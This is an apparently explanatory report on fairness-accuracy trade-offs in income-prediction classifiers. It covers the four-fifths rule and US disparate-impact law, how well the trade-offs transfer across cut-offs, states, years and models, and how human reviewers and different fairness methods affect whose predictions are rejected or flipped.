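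A fixed tolerance also doesn't account for how high the rates are. Rates of 45 and 40 per cent have the same 5-point gap as rates of 9 and 4 per cent, but in the second case the lower rate is less than half the higher one. A ratio captures this difference. The best-known example is the US four-fifths rule for hiring and promotion, which tests whether the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's rate is at least 0.8.

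A ratio target also changes the best thresholds. A flip in the favoured group now counts for only four fifths as much as it would towards closing the gap, so the thresholds become:

favoured group: 1/2 + 0.8t / (2 × its share)

other group: 1/2 − t / (2 × its share)

The table applies all three targets to the invented population of two thirds men and one third women, first with high initial rates and then with low ones. The initial gap is 11.25 points in both cases.

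| Target | Rates from 30% and 18.75% | Accuracy lost | Rates from 15% and 3.75% | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero gap | 26% and 26% | 0.56 points | 11% and 11% | 0.56 points |
| Gap of 5 points | 28% and 23% | 0.17 points | 13% and 8% | 0.17 points |
| Four-fifths ratio | 28% and 23% | 0.14 points | 12.5% and 10% | 0.34 points |

The four-fifths ratio is slightly easier to meet than a 5-point tolerance when the rates are high, but when they are low it allows a gap of only 2.5 points, so meeting it reduces accuracy twice as much.

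Most groups have low positive decision rates on the income benchmarks, so the four-fifths ratio is a demanding target there. The next table shows Black women's positive decision rate in the ACSIncome test divided by white men's.

| Model | No rejection | Uncertainty-only | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Neural network | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| XGBoost | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

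With XGBoost, IFAC lowered both rates by about a quarter, which narrowed the gap between them by 7 points but left their ratio unchanged. With the random forest, white men's rate under IFAC was 36 per cent, so Black women would have needed a rate of 29 per cent to reach four fifths of it. Their rate was 9 per cent, and only about 11 per cent of them have a high income.

Even a perfect classifier would fail, with a ratio of about 0.25 for these two groups and 0.37 for women and men in Adult. To pass on Adult, it would have to wrongly predict a high income for another 13 per cent of women, which would lower its accuracy by about 4 points.

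### What US employment law requires

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A low ratio does not by itself establish a violation, because an employer can still defend a procedure by showing that it is related to the job. Since the rule concerns selection rates, an employer that sends some cases to human reviewers would have to count their decisions as well as the automatic ones.

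The Guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Lending falls under other laws. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII alleges that a neutral practice harms one group more than another. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

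Wilms and Heitz connect this search for a "less discriminatory alternative" to the trade-off curve. If an employer's rule is not on the best possible curve, some other rule has a smaller gap and is at least as accurate. If it is on the curve, every rule with a smaller gap is less accurate. The crucial question is then how much accuracy the law can require an employer to give up.

In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a narrow view of this in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Under the opinion, the person suing must provide evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective. The Office added the words "equally effective", in square brackets, to its quotation of the statute. On this reading, an employer whose rule is already on the curve would not have to accept any loss of accuracy.

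But "equally effective" is hard to apply to measured accuracy. Narrowing the gap by the first few points may reduce accuracy so little that a test on several thousand people cannot detect the loss. A plaintiff could argue that a rule with a smaller gap and no detectable loss is equally effective, while the employer could reply that a small expected loss is still a loss.

The Office also concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results to avoid a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that discarding them violated Title VII, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable.

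An employer may not be able to lawfully use an alternative that looks good on the curve. In the Office's view, even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an employer that picked a setting because it narrowed a racial gap could be at legal risk. Group thresholds are riskier still, because Title VII has prohibited different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests since 1991.

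The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can also still sue, as an employment lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

Federal agencies have nevertheless begun to abandon the Guidelines. In July 2026 OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The National Law Review reports that this would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised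 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An employer that chose four fifths as its target in late 2026 would be relying on a benchmark that the EEOC planned to withdraw.

The law may rule out some settings, but neither the law nor the curve determines which of the remaining ones to use. Suppose two employers can lawfully use any of the six settings in the earlier table. If one is willing to give up 0.15 points of accuracy to close the gap by a point and the other is willing to give up 0.50, the first should choose B and the second should choose E. Both have read the trade-offs correctly. Better data could make the estimates of those trade-offs more precise, but it wouldn't show which employer is right about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

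## Do the curves hold for other thresholds, places, years and models?

Each trade-off curve comes from one file, with one income cut-off, one population and one year, and often from a single trained model. A change in any of these can move the curve, so a developer who uses it to pick a setting may get a different accuracy and gap than expected once the system is in use.

### A different income cut-off

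The Adult dataset records only whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt it from the original survey, they recovered the exact incomes of 49,531 people, so they could set the cut-off anywhere between 6,000 and about 70,000 dollars. At each cut-off they trained boosted trees and tried three ways of reaching demographic parity: changing the data before training, adding a constraint during training, and adjusting the predictions afterwards.

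Both accuracy and the gap varied substantially with the cut-off. Reaching parity lowered accuracy significantly more at cut-offs near 25,000 dollars than near 50,000. A cut-off near 25,000 splits the population roughly in half, because the median income in 1994 was 26,000 dollars, while 50,000 separates the top quarter from the rest.

A made-up income distribution shows why this matters. In it, the logarithms of men's and women's incomes follow bell curves of equal width, half of all people earn more than 26,000 dollars, and 30 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women earn more than 50,000, as in Adult. The last column gives the accuracy that a perfect classifier would lose by closing the gap in a population that is two thirds men.

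| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Difference | Accuracy lost at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 91% | 74% | 17 points | 5.8 points |
| $26,000 | 59% | 32% | 27 points | 9.1 points |
| $50,000 | 30% | 11% | 19 points | 6.3 points |
| $70,000 | 18% | 5% | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Most people clear a very low cut-off and few clear a very high one, so the groups' base rates differ most at cut-offs in between. Parity would usually reduce a real classifier's accuracy less than a perfect one's, but the loss should also peak near the middle. Studies that use Adult's usual cut-off therefore probably show a smaller loss than parity would cause in a decision that splits people more evenly.

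The cut-off also affects how compatible different fairness aims are. When Ding and colleagues enforced demographic parity during training, the gap between the groups' shares of correctly identified high earners widened as the cut-off rose. This is probably because the ratio between the groups' base rates is larger at high cut-offs. In the table, men's base rate is 1.9 times women's at 26,000 dollars and 3.4 times at 70,000. At the highest cut-offs, there were so few high earners that wide error margins on this measure made the three methods hard to compare.

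By 2018, 37 per cent of people in the national ACSIncome file had incomes above the same cut-off. Consumer prices had risen by about 70 per cent since 1994, so a cut-off with the same buying power would have been about 85,000 dollars.

Ding and colleagues compare boosted trees on the two datasets. In the rebuilt Adult data, the trees correctly identified 58.0 per cent of white high earners and 46.5 per cent of Black high earners, a difference of 11.5 points. In ACSIncome the shares were 66.5 and 51.7 per cent, a difference of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that a newer dataset, here 32 times larger, does not necessarily reduce disparities. The warning is fair, but the cut-off had also moved to a different part of the income distribution, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of more data. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag kept the year and cut-off fixed, using more Adult records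 narrowed the difference in false negative rates between men and women.

Some researchers don't use the 50,000-dollar cut-off. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), which studies how anonymising data affects fairness, uses the median income as its default threshold on the rebuilt Adult data. Its results would be hard to compare with those from the usual version, even with the same methods.

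### From one state to another

A fixed cut-off in dollars also falls at a different point in each state's income distribution. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) reports median incomes, after the standard filters, of 45,000 dollars in Connecticut, 36,000 in California and 31,100 in Utah. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's Utah file has a median of 38,000, so it probably covers a different year or uses different filters. Nearly half of Connecticut's workers therefore earn more than 50,000 dollars, compared with a smaller share in Utah.

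Ding and colleagues trained a separate model in each state, then adjusted its predictions to reach parity. The adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. They also tested models trained in one state on data from the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap rose or fell unpredictably, and models that satisfied parity in their original state often didn't in others.

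Group thresholds can fail in this way because the share of a group that scores above a fixed threshold varies between populations. Suppose a developer's thresholds give two groups a positive decision rate of 26 per cent each. In a state where one group has more graduates and works longer hours, more of its members will score above the same threshold, and the two rates will differ again.

A developer working nationally can adjust one model for the whole country or a separate model for each state. Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches, measuring the gap as the rate of positive decisions for white people minus the rate for Black people.

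| Method | Accuracy, national | Gap, national | Accuracy, by state | Gap, by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Data changed before training | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Predictions adjusted after training | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Working state by state raised accuracy by about a point, and enforcing parity lowered it by about 2.5 points either way. That loss was probably larger than necessary. If Black people make up a tenth of the data, as they do in Adult, flipping only their predictions would close the national gap and lower accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

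In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) ran a newer test of transfer between states. They trained logistic regressions on 80,000 Californians, used three other states to choose settings, and tested the results in 11 more. The models could not use a person's race when predicting. The table compares methods set to allow a gap of about 1 point. For the worst state, the last column shows how far the overall share of "high" predictions was from a target based on the unadjusted model.

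| Method | Mean accuracy | Mean gap | Largest miss on overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Constraint during training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Taturyan and colleagues' method | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

Adjusting the model after training removed two thirds of the gap in the new states, but the remaining gap was four times the tolerance. Shifty, an earlier method designed for changing populations, met the tolerance, but it missed the overall rate by a large margin and had low accuracy, which suggests that it predicted "low" for almost everyone.

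The other adjusted models were slightly more accurate than the unadjusted one. A Californian model's estimates may be wrong for people in another state, and a fairness adjustment can happen to correct some of those errors.

Taturyan and colleagues designed their own method for populations that differ in their mix of groups. It combines several logistic regressions so that the overall positive decision rate stays close to the target whatever the mix. The overall rate follows a simple formula, where w is the share of the population in group 1:

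overall rate = rate in group 0 + w × (rate in group 1 − rate in group 0)

If states differed only in their share of white people, going from a state with no white people to one with only white people would change the overall rate by the size of the gap, which is 12 points for the unadjusted model and 4 points for the one adjusted after training. The trends across the test states implied changes of 4 and 22 points respectively. So the states must also differ in other ways, such as the jobs and education of people within each group, and the method's guarantee does not cover those differences.

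### From one year to another

The gap was much more stable over time. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap between white and Black people hardly changed in the unadjusted model, and the model adjusted to satisfy parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018.

They don't explain why the gap was more stable over time than between states. One likely reason is that the national workforce changes little in four years, whereas two states can have very different industries. The four years were also a time of steady economic growth, so they are weak evidence of how the gap would change in a recession or over a longer period. In the Dutch census data that Kamiran and colleagues used, the gap between men and women more than halved in thirty years.

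### Small groups

Even when the population stays the same, a test set may contain too few members of a group to estimate its positive decision rate precisely. With the random forest, Lenders and colleagues report a rate of 18 per cent for men of other races, with a standard error of 7 percentage points.

For a simple random sample of n people with a positive decision rate r, the standard error is:

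standard error = √(r × (1 − r) / n)

By this formula, an error of 7 points at a rate of 18 per cent implies a sample of about 30 people. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 1,500 people.

Such errors matter more when researchers measure the gap as a range, the highest group's rate minus the lowest, because either rate may be extreme by chance. If six groups all had the same true rate and each measurement had a standard error of 7 points, the expected range would be about 18 points. A developer could then give up accuracy to close a gap that does not exist.

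The 34-point range in the ACSIncome test is too large to be an accident of this kind. It is the difference between the rates for white men and Black women, which have standard errors of 2 points and 1 point, so the standard error of the difference is only a little over 2 points.

### Randomness in training

Two neural networks trained on the same records can also have different gaps in error rates between groups. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network on ACSIncome 50 times with the same training and test records and compared men with women. Overall performance was fairly stable, but the differences between men's and women's error rates varied widely.

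A network starts with random weights and then goes through the training records many times, in a new random order on each pass. To separate these two sources of randomness, Ganesh and colleagues measured the disparity after every pass and calculated its correlation between pairs of runs. The average correlation was 0.94 when the runs shared the same order of records but started with different weights, and 0.04 when they shared the same starting weights but used different orders. For the gap in positive decision rates, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.03. The variation therefore came almost entirely from the order of the records.

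The most recent records strongly influence the network because each batch adjusts it towards predicting that batch's examples correctly. High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the share of them whose predictions changed between passes was almost twice that of any other group.

Ganesh and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this effect. They gave trained networks one more pass through the same records, ordered so that the final batches contained equal numbers of high- and low-earning women. This reduced the disparity about as much as established fairness methods. When those batches instead contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one, the disparity was worse than before the extra pass, although overall performance held up.

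A developer who trains many networks and reports the one with the smallest gap may therefore be reporting a chance result. Repeating the training 50 times shows how much the gap varies, but a single run can show this with less computation. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gaps after successive passes through the data in one run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs, so a developer can test one network after each pass instead.

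Published error margins often leave out this variation. Lenders and colleagues calculated theirs by splitting the test data into ten parts, which captures chance differences between people but not between training runs. Their margins therefore understate the uncertainty in the neural network results. Group thresholds offer some protection against variation between training runs, because the developer sets them after training and can choose them for the network that will be used.

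Results also vary with researchers' choices. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites an analysis in which different design and evaluation choices gave a single model very different fairness scores. Someone who wanted a favourable result could pick the choices that produced it.

### How limited data shifts the balance between groups

With limited training data, a developer may also end up at a different point on the curve from the one they chose. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse this problem for a linear model that has to serve two groups. They measure unfairness as the difference between the groups' prediction errors, not their positive decision rates. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the model that minimises:

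λ × (error in group 1) + (1 − λ) × (error in group 2)

With unlimited data, each value of λ would give one point on the best possible curve. A model estimated from a sample has a higher weighted error, but the increase can be small even when each group's error changes much more. Part of the estimation error makes predictions worse for one group and better for the other, and these changes cancel in the weighted sum, so a developer who checks only the overall score would miss them.

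In simulations with 15 features, the error rose more in the group whose features varied more, even though each group had 30 people. The estimated models also tended to be closer to the middle of the curve than the developer intended, as if λ had been less extreme.

Fallah and colleagues prove a limit on how far the estimated models can be from their targets along the whole curve. Each group's contribution to the limit shrinks roughly with the square root of its sample size, so halving that contribution takes four times as many people from the group. Other things being equal, a group one tenth the size of another contributes about three times as much.

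They also find that a developer who already knows how the features vary within each group does best to collect more records from the group with the larger weight or more varied features. If the developer doesn't know this, and the groups differ greatly in how features relate to outcomes, the numbers of records from each group should be closer to equal. In census data, a developer could enlarge a small group by combining several years, which seems reasonable because the gap changed little between 2014 and 2018.

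These simulations used far fewer people than the income benchmarks contain. For a model trained on the national ACSIncome file, the distortion should be small for large groups, but it could still matter for a small racial group in a single state.

### Does the gap depend on the kind of model?

Ordinary models differ more in accuracy than in the gap between groups. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares four such models on the Californian ACSIncome data, without using race as a feature. The gap is the range across five groups: white, Hispanic, Asian, Black and other.

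| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.2% | 35.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 81.8% | 36.1 points |
| Random forest | 79.3% | 33.0 points |
| Small decision tree | 74.7% | 31.8 points |

Switching from boosted trees to the small tree narrows the gap by 3.5 points but lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, more than 2 points for each point of gap closed. Group thresholds lose far less accuracy for the same reduction in the gap. The gaps are about twice the 17.7 points that Ding and colleagues found nationally, but that figure compares only white and Black people. ACSIncome's race column has no Hispanic category, so the Californian study must have used another census variable to identify Hispanic people.

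Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) describes the best-known one, TabPFN, whose developers trained it on millions of artificial tables. It can make predictions for a new dataset from labelled examples, without further training. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a model of this type was 80.8 per cent accurate on ACSIncome before any fairness adjustment, with what appears to be a 14-point gap. With adjustments, TabPFN generally gave better trade-offs than two rival models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds group fairness into the initial training. It tests the result on income and four other census tasks in eight states, the kind of variety needed to find out whether a trade-off transfers.

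Language models can also predict income if a developer turns each record into a sentence. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested three very small ones, with one or two billion parameters, and all performed near chance on Adult. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, one of them was 50 per cent accurate when given no examples and showed no gap between groups on any measure, as a model that always gives the same answer would.

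Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, worked with larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which outsiders cannot retrain or inspect. Their method needs only the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. For ACSIncome, they removed sex and race from each record and asked the model how likely the person was to have a high income. They then asked how likely each of five racial categories would be if the income were high, and again if it were low. This produced ten numbers per person. They corrected these numbers against labelled examples, then trained a small classifier on them with one of three standard fairness methods.

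Asking about race can help a fairness method because the best threshold for a person of unknown group depends on how likely they are to belong to each group. When Xian and colleagues left out the questions about group, the trade-offs on Adult and ACSIncome generally became worse.

To compare whole trade-off curves, they measured the area between each curve and the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, with extra weight on small gaps. The adjusted classifiers generally did better than a random mixture of the unadjusted classifier and that constant answer. More capable language models tended to give better curves. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

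The language models' advantage over ordinary classifiers depended on how much labelled data was available. On Adult, the answers of two open models from Meta's Llama family gave the best trade-offs when there were fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more examples, classifiers trained on the original columns did better. With the most data, classifiers trained on the Llama models' internal representations did best, but closed models do not make these representations available. Asking a closed model of that generation would therefore be of little use to a developer with hundreds of thousands of census records, but might be very useful to one with a few hundred labelled cases.

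## What becomes of the people whose predictions are rejected or flipped?

Selective accuracy and the gap among kept cases leave out everyone whose prediction the system rejected. A reviewer still has to make a decision about those people. Flipping gives everyone an automatic answer, but two methods that close the same gap may change different people's answers.

### How accurate do reviewers have to be?

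The accuracy of a system that uses rejection depends on the reviewers as well as the classifier:

whole-system accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × reviewer accuracy

Reviewer accuracy is the share of rejected cases that reviewers decide correctly. Setting the left-hand side equal to the base classifier's accuracy gives the point at which rejection neither helps nor harms:

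break-even reviewer accuracy = (base accuracy − coverage × selective accuracy) / (1 − coverage)

In the ACSIncome test by Lenders and colleagues, the random forest was 78 per cent accurate on all cases. When it rejected cases for uncertainty alone, with a target of keeping 80 per cent of all cases, it was 83 per cent accurate on those it kept. To keep overall accuracy at 78 per cent, reviewers would have to decide (0.78 − 0.80 × 0.83) / 0.20, or 58 per cent, of the rejected cases correctly.

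| Model | Break-even, uncertainty-only rejection | Break-even, IFAC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 58% | 70% |
| Neural network | 56% | 68% |
| XGBoost | 57% | 69% |

These figures are rough because the published accuracies are whole percentages, and rounding alone could move each result by up to 4.5 points. But the two rules differ by about 12 points for all three models.

If the system only rejects predictions and flips none, the break-even figure is the base classifier's accuracy on the rejected cases. Reviewers who confirmed every withheld prediction would reproduce the base classifier, including its 34-point gap. Break-even is higher for IFAC because it sends reviewers more predictions that are both confident and correct, so a reviewer who changes one is more likely to introduce an error.

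If reviewers were right 65 per cent of the time under either rule, whole-system accuracy with the random forest would be 79.4 per cent after uncertainty-only rejection, slightly better than with no rejection, but only 77 per cent after IFAC. At this coverage, whole-system accuracy falls by 1 point for every 5 points that reviewers are below the break-even figure.

The calculation counts a decision as correct if it matches the recorded income, which is an awkward standard for IFAC. Lenders and colleagues describe a Black woman in management whose "low" prediction IFAC rejected. Similar white men had the same education and working hours, and most had high incomes. Lenders and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could reasonably change her prediction to "high". But if her employer underpaid her, her recorded income is "low" and the reviewer's correction counts as an error.

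### How well do people predict incomes?

None of the income-data rejection studies described here measured what reviewers decide. Lenders and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public guessed the incomes of people in the Adult dataset.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, recruited 72 people online. Each participant saw eight facts about a person and, for each fact, the share of people with that characteristic who had a high income. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they predicted 40 more, earning 5 cents for each correct final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. The cases came in equal numbers from five levels of model confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. Before seeing any information from the model, participants were right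 65 per cent of the time, while the model was right 75 per cent of the time.

The participants' average of 65 per cent does not show that they would beat the break-even figure of 57 as reviewers, because it includes many easy cases that a system would not reject. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, although the difference was smaller where the model was unsure. People like these would therefore fall short of break-even at any coverage if a system chose cases by confidence alone. This conclusion is less firm for IFAC, which also selects cases for other reasons.

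Professional reviewers might do better, especially if they could ask for a payslip or phone the applicant. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most important feature, and telling participants that they had information the model lacked. This did not significantly change how accurate participants' final answers were relative to the model's. But the test was weak, because removing marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 per cent.

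In a pilot for *Who Should I Trust* (2023), people working without help were right about 70 per cent of the time on 20 randomly chosen cases from the Adult dataset. Always answering "low" would be right for 76 per cent of the whole dataset, though that figure could easily be ten points higher or lower in a sample of 20. A separate small test found no relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy, so a reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to which cases need a second opinion.

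### Should reviewers see the uncertain prediction?

Rejection usually means that the reviewer decides without the model's answer. The alternative is to show the answer with a warning that it is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the first approach (selective abstention) with the second (selective friction) under UK law. The paper is a legal analysis with two hypothetical cases, one about consumer credit and one about the risk of reoffending, so it provides no new measurements of what reviewers do.

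Rejection and flipping apply to the same people. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is one half. With two possible answers, entropy ranks cases in the same order as the standard rule. The 0.68 confidence cut-off in an earlier example corresponds to an entropy of about 0.90.

One objection to withholding uncertain predictions is that it creates two decision processes. Some loan applicants get a decision that combines the lender's judgement with the model's, while others wait longer and depend on one loan officer. If the model is less certain about minority applicants, they will go through the slower, less consistent process more often. Withholding also discards information, since even an uncertain prediction may improve a borderline decision. On the Adult dataset, though, Cooper and colleagues found that their system withheld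 predictions for men more often than for women, so a lender would have to check which groups are affected most.

A warning avoids these problems but has its own risks. The lender may ignore it and follow the model. Sargeant and colleagues worry more that the warning will make the lender nervous about an applicant the model predicts is a low risk, and that the lender will then refuse the loan. If lenders do this more often to members of one group, the warning harms the people it should protect. They cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. They attribute this finding to lenders, but the study they cite appears to concern bail judges.

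Experiments on income prediction give little reason to expect warnings to improve accuracy. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), 94 participants predicted incomes for 20 people from the Adult dataset, then saw a model's answers, with or without its confidence. The model's confidence averaged 60 per cent for half the cases and 90 per cent for the other half. Participants who saw the confidence were less likely to end up wrong when the model was wrong, but more likely to end up wrong when it was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

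Zhang and colleagues found much the same. Showing people the model's confidence made them follow its predictions more often when that confidence was above 80 per cent, but their final answers were no more accurate. The researchers attribute this to the same cases being hard for both people and the model, so when the model's confidence was low, people had no better answer to put in place of its prediction.

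Zhang and colleagues also showed nine other participants how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction. This neither helped them judge when to trust the model nor made their answers more accurate. Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit, and IFAC explains its rejections in another way, with examples of similar people who were treated differently. But reviewers may not make better decisions just because a system explains why it rejected a case.

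Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a warning is easier to defend legally than withholding the prediction, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions. The averages from the two experiments cannot resolve their main concern either, because warnings could shift errors from one group to another without changing overall accuracy.

### Choosing cases with the reviewer in mind

A system could also take the reviewer's strengths into account when deciding which cases to hand over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. They train the model to reduce the whole system's errors, counting the model's error when it predicts and the reviewer's when it defers.

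If all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is to hand over a case when

reviewer's probability of being right > max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose the model is 60 per cent confident about one person and 74 per cent confident about another. A system that rejects predictions based only on uncertainty would send the first case to the reviewer before the second. But if the reviewer has a 55 per cent chance of being right about the first person and an 80 per cent chance of being right about the second, the system should send the second case first. Rejection based only on uncertainty is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for everyone.

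Madras and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS, the dataset about criminal defendants, and on hospital records. They had no real reviewers, so they trained other classifiers to simulate them, using information that the base model lacked. On COMPAS, the simulated reviewer was wrong 24 per cent of the time and the base model 29 per cent.

One experiment made the COMPAS reviewer unreliable by reversing 30 per cent of its decisions about defendants below the average age. A model that learned to defer handed the reviewer fewer cases involving these younger defendants and more involving older ones. The best combination of model and reviewer was more accurate than either the reviewer or the base model alone, even though the reviewer was now less accurate overall than the model. Another experiment gave the reviewer a strong bias between groups, and the model compensated partly by handing over different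 shares of each group's cases.

These results show what a system can gain from information about a reviewer's weaknesses, but real reviewers are less predictable than a classifier with known faults. *Who Should I Trust* describes a small test on Adult in which 30 people each predicted 20 incomes. The system used each participant's answers to build a simple set of rules that imitated their decisions, and the participant could then correct the rules. For each new case, the system found ten similar people whose incomes were known, predicted what the participant would have said about each, and estimated how often the participant would have been right.

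The test covered cases where either the participant or the model was right, but not both. Comparing the participant's estimated accuracy with the model's confidence identified the right one in 76.4 per cent of these cases. Trusting the model whenever its confidence was above 0.7 did so in 66.7 per cent. The cases were chosen so that the model was only 70 per cent accurate, about as good as unaided people, which probably left more room for improvement than ordinary use would. Still, the result suggests that a developer could improve on rejecting predictions by uncertainty alone by first recording a few dozen decisions from each reviewer.

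### The same gap, different people

Usually no one reviews the predictions that are flipped. Whose predictions are flipped depends heavily on the method. In *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023), Krco, Laugel and colleagues applied several methods for reaching demographic parity to Adult and four other datasets, and compared each method's predictions with those of an ordinary neural network. They tuned the methods to have similar accuracy and fairness where possible.

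The table shows three of the methods on Adult. "Fair representations" rewrites the records to hide each person's sex before training, and "adversarial training" penalises the classifier if a second model can predict a person's sex from its output. The last two columns show the share of all predictions that changed, averaged over ten runs, and the share that changed in every run.

| Method | Accuracy | Men's positive decision rate | Women's positive decision rate | Changed, average | Changed in every run |
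|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 84.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% | – | – |
| Fair representations | 81.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reject option classification | 82.3% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

All three methods almost closed the gap, and their accuracies were within 1.5 points of one another. But out of every 10,000 people, about 1,760 would get a positive prediction with fair representations and 910 with reject option classification, compared with about 2,160 with the base classifier.

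Krco and colleagues also measured how far the methods agreed about whose predictions to change. They divided the number of people whose predictions every method changed by the number whose predictions at least one method changed. This overlap was below 9 per cent on all five datasets. The measure is strict, because a single unusual method can lower it. One method, exponentiated gradient reduction, chooses at random among several classifiers for each prediction. On Adult, it changed 18.9 per cent of predictions on average but only 0.06 per cent in every run. It was also only 77 per cent accurate, so it was not really comparable with the others. Group thresholds changed only 8.6 per cent of predictions, so the overlap on Adult could not have exceeded 45 per cent even if each smaller set of people had been inside the larger ones, but the measured overlap was far lower.

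Some changes widen the gap between men and women that the methods are meant to narrow. At least 15 per cent of the changes made by fair representations on Adult, and 37 per cent of those made by exponentiated gradient reduction, gave a man a "high" prediction or took one away from a woman. The gap can also persist among younger people when it is small overall. Under most of the methods, the lower of the two sexes' rates of "high" predictions was above 90 per cent of the higher rate overall, but less than half of it among people younger than about 26.

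Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, examined how a model ranks people of the same sex. On Adult, adversarial training kept about nine in ten pairs of women, and about the same share of pairs of men, in the base classifier's order. The fair representations method kept only about half the pairs in order, as a random shuffle would, and its scores were useless for telling high earners from low earners within either sex.

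Changing how a model ranks people can make the ranking more accurate. With adversarial training, the chance that the model ranked a random high-earning woman above a random low-earning one rose from 81.1 to 83.4 per cent. For men, the equivalent figure rose from 82.6 to 84.3 per cent.

Goethals and colleagues also found that the overall positive decision rate on Adult varied from 0.5 to 39.3 per cent, depending on the method. Reject option classification produced the highest rate, but Krco and colleagues got a rate of only about 9 per cent with it. The difference probably lies in how each team applied the method. Goethals and colleagues used the AIF360 version, which is tuned for the best balanced accuracy and therefore favours positive predictions. The version used by Krco and colleagues apparently flipped only men, because women's rate did not change, whereas the original method gives a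 "high" prediction to every woman inside the band. Neither result can therefore be assumed to hold for reject option classification in general.

### Is the choice of people arbitrary?

Krco and colleagues argue that choosing a method by its accuracy and gap alone makes it arbitrary whose predictions change. If two methods score equally well but only one takes away a particular man's "high" prediction, he could fairly ask why he lost it and another man didn't. The developer's choice of method is a poor reason, and chance variation between training runs is a worse one.

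Group thresholds flip the predictions closest to the original threshold, so a man loses a "high" prediction only if every man with a lower score loses his too. They also flipped predictions for nearly the same people in every run on Adult, partly because the experiment used the same trained network each time. Retraining the network could change people's scores and therefore whose predictions flip. Some methods that equalise error rates after training instead flip predictions at random within a group, whatever people's scores.

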